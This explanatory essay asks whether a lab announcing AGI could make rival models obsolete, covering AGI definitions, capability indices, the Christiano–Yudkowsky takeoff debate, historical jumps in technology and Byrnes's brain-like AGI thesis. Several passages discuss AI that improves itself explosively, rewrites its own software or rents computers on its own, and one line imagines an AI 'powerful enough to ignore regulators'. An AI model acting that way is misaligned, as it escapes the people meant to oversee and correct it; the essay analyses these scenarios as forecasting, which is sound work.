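# Whether a leading lab could reach AGI quickly, and what an AGI announcement would mean for rival models

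## What AGI means and how a lead is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. The term began in a few technical papers, but the companies that build the most capable AI models now use it for their goal, and sometimes for what they have already built. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI claims AGI may have arrived or become imminent with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, declared the "AGI era" that month.

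If a lab announced AGI tomorrow, the competing models people rely on would work as well as before. They would become obsolete only if the new system were much better and stayed much better for long enough to matter. The term "AGI" doesn't specify how large that advantage is or how long it lasts.

### What the word covers

The most quoted definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's promise about rivals depends on this definition. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

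Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a more graded scheme called "Levels of AGI". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate a system on two scales. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle, and performance is how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison is only with literate, fluent adults. An "Emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, with "Superhuman" as the top level. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, though it may do far better on some. It must also be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks.

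Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, which is a stricter standard than being able to do most tasks. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding, "And I mean all." *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* gives two of his conditions. The system should perform consistently across all cognitive tasks, with no surprising weak spots, and it should be able to invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. One test is whether it could have arrived at relativity with the information Einstein had. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Hassabis said his definition had never changed and included an "Einstein Test" among his criteria.

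One system can pass one of these definitions and fail another. Imagine a model that works like a solid but unexceptional professional, say at the 60th percentile of skilled adults, on nearly every cognitive task. It is a Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think fits the older definition by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The same authors match OpenAI's threshold to Virtuoso, so on their reading the model falls well short of the Charter. (That reading is debatable, since "outperform humans" might only mean beating the typical worker.)

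Now suppose the model beats almost every specialist at most paid work but never comes up with a new theory. It meets the Charter's definition, but Hassabis would still not call it AGI. If a person also has to assign and check each piece of its work, it arguably fails the Charter's definition too, because it is no longer highly autonomous. Its DeepMind level stays the same because that scheme grades autonomy separately, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. One lab could therefore announce AGI while another with a nearly identical system denies having it.

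Verdicts on existing models vary just as widely. Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares mainly about generality and concludes that AGI arrived with those language models several years ago. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach looks at how a system learns and objects that a truly intelligent one would not need to train on the whole internet first.

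No agreed test could decide between them. Existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that even for the DeepMind levels, the choice of tests and any later revision remain tied to DeepMind, which is itself a competitor. Some definitions leave out ability. An overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mentions one that defines AGI as $100 billion in profit, which a company could reach by selling more of its existing products.

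### Gradual or sudden, slow or fast

Debates about how AGI will arrive often confuse speed with continuity. Speed is how much calendar time a given improvement takes, while continuity is whether each advance is about as large as past progress led people to expect. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, separates the two, treats continuity as a measure of surprise, and notes that people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it.

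Progress can be slow or fast, and predictable or unpredictable, in any combination. Slow progress can follow a predictable line for decades, or stagnate for years between breakthroughs that nobody foresaw. Fast progress can follow a curve that forecasters could have drawn in advance, or a single system can jump far above that curve and keep accelerating.

Recent AI progress has been fast but gradual. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model one score for general capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Since then, Epoch AI finds, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason this way. The faster trend is still close to a straight line, and none of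 the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 lies much more than two points away from it. A sudden leap would be, for example, a single release that beat the previous record by 28 points, equal to two years of progress at the current pace.

If progress is steady, a competitor can be only a few months behind a leader that is improving very fast. A sudden leap by the leader could put the competitor years behind overnight, even if progress had been slow until then.

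### How models are compared

The simplest way to compare models is with a single benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. For example, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar interactive environments, build a picture of how they work, infer a goal and plan towards it. A benchmark result has a concrete meaning, but Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly this happens. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a results page for the model Anthropic released in November 2025, records 5% for that model and a best score of 100%. If two models both score 100%, one may still be much stronger.

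The ECI gets around saturation by joining many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the score to expect from a model of a given capability. In the standard form of such a curve, a model with capability $C$ should score

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ and steepness $a$, which comes to 50% where $C$ equals $D$. Some models have taken both older and newer benchmarks, and these overlaps let the fit place everything on one line, including models that have no test in common. Two models fix the units: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) counts as 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) as 150.

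A single overall score doesn't show what a model is good at. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 152 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro 151, but GPT-5 Pro scored 20% to Claude's 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark, and 48% to 14% on a set of chess puzzles.

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, also combines evaluations in areas such as scientific coding and factual knowledge. The company keeps some of the test data private so that labs have less chance to tune their models to it. It publishes costs alongside scores, and cost can matter as much as rank. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task.

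This index has a weakness in that its scores depend heavily on test conditions. Five days before that tie, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 alone in first place and put Astra's gain over its predecessor at four points, compared with six in the later report. The effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering, makes a far larger difference. On one Artificial Analysis results page, Astra scores 43 at its lowest setting and 57 at its highest. Comparing one lab's model at full effort with a rival's at medium effort could therefore show a lead that is due only to the settings.

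METR's time horizon is easier to picture than a point score because it is measured in time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, many of them in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time the people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish it in minutes. Epoch AI finds that the horizon and the ECI both began to rise faster during 2024, which is some evidence that they track something real. METR has too few long tasks in its current set and considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, so the measure is weakest for the most capable models.

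### From a gap in points to a lag in months

A capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same date. For the question of obsolescence, time is the more useful unit: how long will the follower need to reach the score that the leader already has? This is the lag, and a rough estimate of it takes one division:

$$\text{lag} \approx \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

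In Epoch's figures of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 and Anthropic's newest model scored 165. The frontier, meaning the best performance of any released model, rises by 14 to 15 points a year, depending on where the count starts. At that rate, a two-point gain takes 49 to 52 days, so GPT-6 Astra, the model at the centre of the AGI claims, led its closest Anthropic rival by less than two months of ordinary progress.

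Even that small lead is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent top models extend about three points to either side of the estimate. Claude Fable 5, which holds the record in Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, has an estimate of 162.5 and an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The true order of two models that differ by two points could therefore be the reverse. The scale also shifts when Epoch re-estimates it. Claude Opus 4.5 has 150 points in the September table and 152 on Epoch's page for the model, where the best score of any model is already 173. Subtracting a score in one edition from a score in another would mix real progress with rescaling.

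The division also assumes that the follower improves smoothly at the frontier's pace, but labs improve in steps, one release at a time. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, it scored 153.1 in Epoch AI's table, and Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 146.9. The gap of 6.1 points converts to a little over five months, but Anthropic overtook Gemini 3 Pro after only eleven weeks, with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's next models were presumably well under way when Gemini 3 Pro came out. The converted figure is best read as an estimate of how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The follower can take less time than that to catch up, or a good deal more.

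A small gap on the index can also mean a large difference in use. Epoch AI explains that where a benchmark's curve is steep, a little extra capability raises the score a lot. If a valuable job has a similarly steep curve, a model two points ahead might do it reliably while the runner-up still fails too often to be worth paying for. The runner-up would then be obsolete for that job, but only until its next release or two.

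The main dispute is whether lags would stay this short as AI approaches AGI. Those who expect gradual progress think many labs will advance along the same path in modest steps, so the first AGI will have close rivals from the start. Those who expect a sudden leap think that finding a missing insight or crossing a critical threshold could put one system far ahead of all others at once. Others expect rapid acceleration once AI systems do the work of AI research, at which point a lead of a few weeks could widen until nobody can close it. Sceptics reply that AGI is still distant, or that human ability is not a single threshold that a machine could cross on a particular day.

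## The case for a gradual path

The best-known argument for a gradual path is "Takeoff speeds", a February 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He agrees that AI could eventually transform the world at enormous speed, but he disagrees with those who expect a sudden leap about the years before that. He thinks AI will be "merely very powerful" before it is incredibly powerful, and that these earlier systems will already have changed the world a great deal.

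### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and invest heavily in it, which would lead many developers to look for any worthwhile improvement. He also thinks that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make than the thing itself. Most technologies combine many smaller innovations, and a product that lacks one or two usually still works to some degree. If many teams want the same result, one of them will probably build a worse version before anyone builds the better one.

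The argument also depends on the premise that the slightly worse version has almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a line-by-line commentary on the essay followed by a conversation, quotes Christiano as expecting the worse version to bring economic growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as the better one would. The commentator, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the leading proponent of the view that progress will come in a sudden leap, and he disputes this premise most strongly. He argues that a system can contain nearly all the parts of its successor and still achieve almost nothing.

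Christiano supports the premise by arguing that someone would profit from a weaker system first. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised $5 billion to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to the $5 billion project, since someone with a smaller budget could have got there earlier with a still weaker system. The argument fails only if no weaker system is worth selling.

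### The output test

Christiano's test for his view uses world output, the total value of the goods and services that the world produces. He predicts that output will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Steady growth that doubles output in $T$ years has an annual rate of

$$g = 2^{1/T} - 1$$

which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or just under 3% a year.

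If growth runs at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years and then reaches 100%, output grows to 2.4 times its starting level in the first four years, so Christiano is right. If growth instead stays at 3% for three years, rises to 10% in the fourth and then jumps to 100%, output grows by only a fifth before the year of 100% growth, and he is wrong.

Christiano called this view "slow takeoff", even though output would grow 19% a year. He gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

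He measures output because the dispute is about whether weaker systems matter, and test scores can't settle that. A model could improve steadily on a benchmark for years while remaining useless for paid work, then have sudden effects once it became good enough to replace whole departments.

The test is flawed because output depends on much besides AI. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to hold back even very capable systems, so output could stay on its old trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators appears. The result would also come far too late for anyone deciding whether to drop a rival's model after an AGI announcement.

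A world that failed the test would be very unusual by historical standards. Daniel Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. One possible case is the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, though the records are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 don't qualify, because output had already doubled once in the preceding era before it fell back.

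### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research project founded by researchers from Berkeley, examined whether technologies generally improve without sudden leaps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, and Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. Because they picked promising cases, their results give a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

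For each case they chose a measure with historical data, such as the length of the longest bridge span, and estimated how fast it had been improving. They then counted how many years early each new record arrived:

$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{old record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the old record}$$

If a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800, its increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. The increase took five years, so the measure has jumped 95 years ahead of its earlier trend.

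The size of a jump depends on how one extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had been accelerating towards infinity at a finite date, as the data on warships suggest. The researchers therefore used their judgement to separate "robust" jumps, which clearly broke with the past, from doubtful ones.

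Of the 38 trends examined, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years' progress, and 12 contained a robust jump of at least a hundred years'. Ten events produced all the robust jumps of that size.

| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
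| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the ocean | 351 (military payloads) |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
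| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) looks at why these jumps happened. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered physical process. Chemical explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to twice its power over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. The jump in transatlantic speed came when aeroplanes crossed a range threshold. They had been getting faster for years, but none could set a record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then it was around four times as fast as the best passenger liner.

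Several of the jumps were much less useful than their size would lead you to expect. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but it could hit nothing smaller than a city. Even for nuclear weapons, AI Impacts found no clear improvement in destruction per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak. These cases fit Christiano's expectation that competition makes progress gradual on the things people pay for, while jumps remain possible on everything else. The missile fits his view less well, because it was a jump in how quickly weapons could be delivered, which governments badly wanted.

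A large jump doesn't guarantee a long lead, either. The 1987 superconductor was 140 years ahead of the trend, but later that year another material beat it by ten more years of progress. The first discovery had opened up a family of similar materials. AI labs can keep their methods secret, which might protect a lead for longer, but rivals who know that something is possible have a better idea of what to try.

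The study counts only jumps worth ten years or more of earlier progress, which seriously limits what it can show about rival AI models. It lists chess programs as a trend without a jump, but AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years of earlier chess progress. A lab that was suddenly two years ahead could make its competitors' models obsolete, and the rarity of century-sized jumps is only weak evidence against that.

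### Arguments for a jump near AGI

AI Impacts lists eleven reasons AGI could be an exception even if jumps are rare in general, and finds none of them convincing. Grace (2018) explains in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that she began collecting these arguments because the debate had changed few minds. She also admits that she is probably missing something, because many people who have thought about the question disagree with her.

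Two of the arguments come from biology. Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees after a short period of separate evolution, and a larger brain may account for much of the difference. AI Impacts replies that evolution did not select for skill in science or engineering. A developer aiming for that skill would probably have found something chimp-sized that did science a little worse than people do. Human success may also depend more on language and shared knowledge than on individual intelligence. And if adding hardware produces outsized gains, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it before they reach AGI.

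Large jumps in progress have been rare even though people have discovered many simple things, so a sudden jump to AGI may be unlikely even if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered several board games, may have been a large jump. AI Impacts had not checked, but thought that one jump among many areas of AI would change little.

Other arguments for a sudden jump start from how easily software can be copied. Once one AGI exists, its developer could run a vast number of copies on the computers used to train it. AI Impacts points out that an audio player can be copied just as easily, yet a new one mostly replaces slightly worse players that people already have. Copying can magnify a jump that has another cause, but it can't produce one by itself.

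A machine that matches people at their best skills will probably be far better than they are at others. The first car safe enough to drive itself, for example, might be superb at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that people usually benefit from such strengths earlier, by using tools such as navigation computers. It concedes that this doesn't always work, because a slow human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed.

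A new kind of technology can start at a high level on some measure, as the first aeroplane did by being 40 feet wide. AI Impacts doubts that this happens with anything people care about, as some expect, because earlier technologies would already have been making progress towards the same end. People also differ widely in skill, and a machine will overtake them at different tasks at different times. This is a reason to doubt the burst of value that others expect when machines become slightly more competitive than people.

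The remaining two arguments, about thresholds in value and about AI that improves itself, are harder to dismiss and are discussed again below. Most of the replies rely on the fact that other technologies have the same feature and seldom jump. This works well against each argument alone, but less well against a technology that has all these features at once, because no ship or explosive in the historical study had them all.

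### What to expect from an AGI announcement

If progress is gradual and several labs are competing, a system announced as AGI should be somewhat better than its rivals, which should match it within months. The announcing lab's previous model and its competitors' current ones would already be doing much of the same work, so customers would notice the difference mainly on the hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra's lead of less than two months over its nearest Anthropic rival in September 2026 fits this pattern.

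This prediction depends on competition. One lab could improve in small steps and still pull far ahead of its rivals if it had much more computing power or kept its best models to itself. The slightly worse versions Christiano describes would exist, but the leader would own all of them. The prediction would be wrong if, a year after the announcement, the new system were still doing valuable work that no rival could do at any price.

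### Smooth on which measure?

Yudkowsky objects that progress may look gradual only after somebody has found the right measure to plot. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. It gets a paper in a third-tier journal in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. Almost nobody would experience this as a constant rate of progress.

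The two sides disagreed about what to conclude from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the debate, pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that no one could tell from that trend what score would make a model useful rather than a toy, so someone could have forecast the score correctly and still missed everything interesting about the model.

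Christiano responded by letting his critics choose the measure. He was willing to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or performance on any benchmark already in use. This answers the charge of hindsight well, since he makes the forecast before the data arrive. It answers Gwern less well, because a company that wants to know when AI will manage its accounts without supervision has no trend to extend until some model can do part of the job.

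There is also an economic argument for a gradual path. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would pay correspondingly more. Bullet speed might jump while value for money barely changed. Similarly, if everyone knows that AGI would be enormously valuable, several labs should be spending heavily to reach it, and the winner is unlikely to be far ahead. AI Impacts presents the argument as theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

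It also requires people to see the threshold coming. Grace suggests that nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump partly because they were already worth a huge effort by the time people understood that they were possible. Labs today know that AGI would be valuable, but they may not know which method will produce it. *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement*, which argues against the gradualists, concedes that very profitable technologies are seldom delayed for years by the lack of a breakthrough that someone could have made sooner. Its counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat in 2025. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but neither industry had nearly as many researchers as are now looking for better AI.

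### A technology that does research

Yudkowsky thinks the historical record is a poor guide to AI, because the researchers behind its steady trends had roughly the same minds throughout. Unlike a bridge, an AI could design a better version of itself, and the researcher would then change along with the product.

He compares the change to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces $k$ new ones on average, a single neutron leads to an average of $k^n$ neutrons after $n$ rounds. With $k = 0.999$, the expected number after 10,000 rounds is about 0.00005, so the reaction has almost certainly died out. With $k = 1.001$, it is about 22,000 and still growing. A tiny improvement in an AI's ability to do research might likewise turn a process that dies out into one that keeps growing.

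Christiano replies that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Human researchers already keep AI improving, and AI can gradually take over more of their work. Astral Codex Ten explains that a breakthrough will need only a tiny amount of human labour before it needs none, so the last step to full automation makes little difference. It also questions the nuclear comparison, because nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons being lost, and any system that can reliably improve itself is already past the threshold.

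Yudkowsky and AI Impacts both accept that AI progress involves a feedback loop, but they disagree about its strength. Yudkowsky accepts that AI will pass through a mediocre stage but thinks it could last a month, or even an hour. AI Impacts disagrees because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. It would change its mind if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth.

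Even if Christiano is right about this, rival models could still fall badly behind. Suppose a competitor is three months behind the leader, which is a modest gap at the current pace. If AI speeds up progress tenfold, those three months would contain two and a half years of progress at the current pace. The competitor would still reach the leader's present level in three months, but until then its customers would be using a far weaker system.

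## The case for a sudden leap

A "sudden leap" can mean that a lab jumps to AGI from earlier systems that had mattered little, or that it reaches AGI in ordinary steps and its AI then improves explosively. The researcher Ben Garfinkel called the jump to AGI "sudden emergence". *Sudden emergence*, a wiki page on AI takeoff, contrasts it with an "explosive aftermath" and notes that people who predict a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

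If AGI emerges suddenly, rival models are far behind on the day of the announcement. If an intelligence explosion follows AGI, the announced system may be barely better than its rivals at first, then pulls ahead over the following weeks or months.

### What evolution did with a slightly different brain

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a jump to AGI comes from human evolution. Astral Codex Ten explains that neuron counts roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships. AI labs might likewise get modest improvements each time they enlarge their models, until one enlargement produces AGI.

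The change was also quick, taking about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Scaled to the seven decades of AI research, that would be about one year. Astral Codex Ten, which makes this comparison, admits that it is forced.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks whether intelligence became harder to improve as it grew. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the one before, the later step should have taken far longer or achieved far less. He concedes the gains are hard to quantify, but he thinks brain sizes, tools and campfires suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

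His other evidence is that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better mental "software" apparently made more "hardware" worth having. A better algorithm might similarly make the computers a lab already owns more valuable.

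Evolution achieved all this by blind trial and error. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and when it does spread, it takes 875 generations to do so in a population of 500,000. Yudkowsky therefore expects engineers, who can plan ahead, to have an easier time than evolution did.

Christiano and AI Impacts both reply that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could go unused for millions of years, because chimpanzees had little use for it. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it does, sales go from near zero to millions overnight. AI labs, by contrast, test their models for useful skills all the time, and they would quickly adopt a trivial change that made a product ten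 times better.

In his reply, Yudkowsky points out that evolution never selected humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting intelligence was general enough to build reactors. He accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality directly, but he doubts that they must first build a system with most of a human's generality and a fraction of the impact.

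Christiano's objection seriously weakens the case for a sudden leap, because it removes the most obvious reason to expect a gain that everyone has missed. A weaker claim still holds, which is that a modest change to a mind can have enormous effects, and labs could overlook one that they don't know how to test for.

If people owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, as AI Impacts suggests, they may have passed a threshold that can be crossed only once. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past that threshold, since AIs could copy whole skills from one another, whereas people have to teach each other. He also gives the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. Language models are another reason to doubt that better sharing would cause a sudden leap, since they already learn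 from a huge amount of human writing.

### When improvement feeds on itself

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction supports the idea that progress might be explosive once an AI is good enough at improving AI, but it isn't evidence of how suddenly a lab would reach that point.

In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, which made 14 doublings, or growth of about 16,000 times. The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same average on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

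The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how soon each gain can produce the next, as well as on the size of the gains. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that grows by only 0.1% an hour. If the hourly gains can be reinvested, a year of them multiplies the money by

$$1.001^{8760} \approx 6{,}300$$

An AI that must wait for new chip factories would improve slowly. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can make large gains by rewriting its own software or renting more computers, with little delay between improvements.

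He says explicitly that he isn't arguing by analogy, and he describes three possible outcomes. Improvements could become so much harder that the process fizzles out. They could feed into a growing world economy without any single AI pulling away, which is roughly the view he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. Or they could explode. His reasons for expecting an explosion are that evolution met no steep rise in difficulty and that human minds are far from the best possible design. (Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.)

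Yudkowsky predicts that a self-improving AI will either stall without outside help or take off, with only a narrow range in between. Astral Codex Ten doubts this. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but need a brilliant professor to solve certain problems, so a mind can evidently do two-thirds of research without being able to do all of it. For a takeoff to come without warning, better AI would have to hardly help research for a long time and then suddenly help enormously. Evolution provides little evidence for such a jump.

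AI systems now help with AI research, and so far their progress has neither stalled nor exploded. This only weakly tests Yudkowsky's prediction, because people still direct the work and produce much of the improvement.

### One missing idea

A jump to AGI needs no feedback loop if today's methods lack something essential. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks they do. He predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, however much developers improve them. People can do this, and the instructions for building a human brain fit in a fairly small genome. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm nobody yet understands, which runs in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

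He thinks a system with this algorithm could match a person in ability and speed on roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, and that the same card could train it from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the computing power used for language models in 2022, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations compared with $2 \times 10^{25}$ for his example, GPT-4. In practice he expects researchers to use ten or more data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

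One commenter on the post estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, 15 times Byrnes's figure, and that a training run of that size cost around $200,000 in 2025. If either number is right, many small companies and university groups could afford the hardware.

Byrnes also expects it to take very little research to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years over two years at most. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes argues that language models become useful early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it did anything that language models couldn't. AlphaZero, which learned board games without human examples, needed a lot of work to reach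 the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it.

Commenters reply that one idea is rarely enough. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but developers still needed years to turn it into today's systems. The brain might combine 20 innovations. Each step in evolution usually has to be useful when it appears, so a developer who had found only some of the 20 should get a weaker or more expensive AGI first. Another commenter defends Byrnes with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder working engines, but someone copying a modern one part by part might have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

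A similar objection applies to the tiny hardware requirement. Early versions of an algorithm tend to be inefficient, and the big labs have enough computers to run them anyway. One commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much larger cluster would train a system that automates big parts of AI research. The commenter also estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play, which is enough to slow a small team down.

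Byrnes asks his critics what would hold progress back for years after the core idea had been found. If faster chips or more copies easily make up for a system's weaknesses, something else must be the bottleneck, and he can't see what it would be. His critics point to the remaining innovations and the slow work of making the algorithm efficient. These bottlenecks seem at least as plausible as his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. But nobody knows how the cortex works, so neither side can say how many innovations it contains.

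The steady rise of language models can't settle this either, because Byrnes is talking about a different method. The writer Gwern argues that a smooth trend is often a series of inventions, each bringing rapid gains that then level off. The trend stops if nobody finds the next invention, and a new one can also carry a field well past the old methods. Yudkowsky complains that people find smoothness only in hindsight. He concedes, according to Astral Codex Ten, that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could say where on a smooth curve the dramatic changes occur, but we have only one planet to observe.

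Yudkowsky predicts a sudden leap and Christiano doesn't, but both expect steady growth until shortly before it would happen, so Yudkowsky's view is hard to refute. Byrnes's argument is easier to refute, because its main premise is wrong if language models go on to run large projects without human help.

### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers a simple way to compare these arguments. Byrnes uses its formula, which is qualitative:

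$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress can speed up because developers put in more effort or because each improvement gets easier.

Imagine two equally good labs that each apply 15 units of effort a year. A gain of one point on some capability index costs one unit, so both labs improve by 15 points a year, about the pace of the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One of them then has an idea that cuts the cost to a tenth of a unit:

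$$\frac{15}{0.1} = 150 \text{ points a year}$$

Five weeks later, the leader has gained about 15 points and its rival has gained 1.5. The gap of 13.5 points equals nearly 11 months of the rival's progress. After six months, the gap is 67.5 points, or four and a half years of the rival's progress.

Now suppose the rival learns the idea after five weeks. It also starts improving by 150 points a year and reaches the leader's five-week level in 33 days instead of 11 months. The rival's model had the same score in both cases, so a customer couldn't have predicted from the score how long the rival would take.

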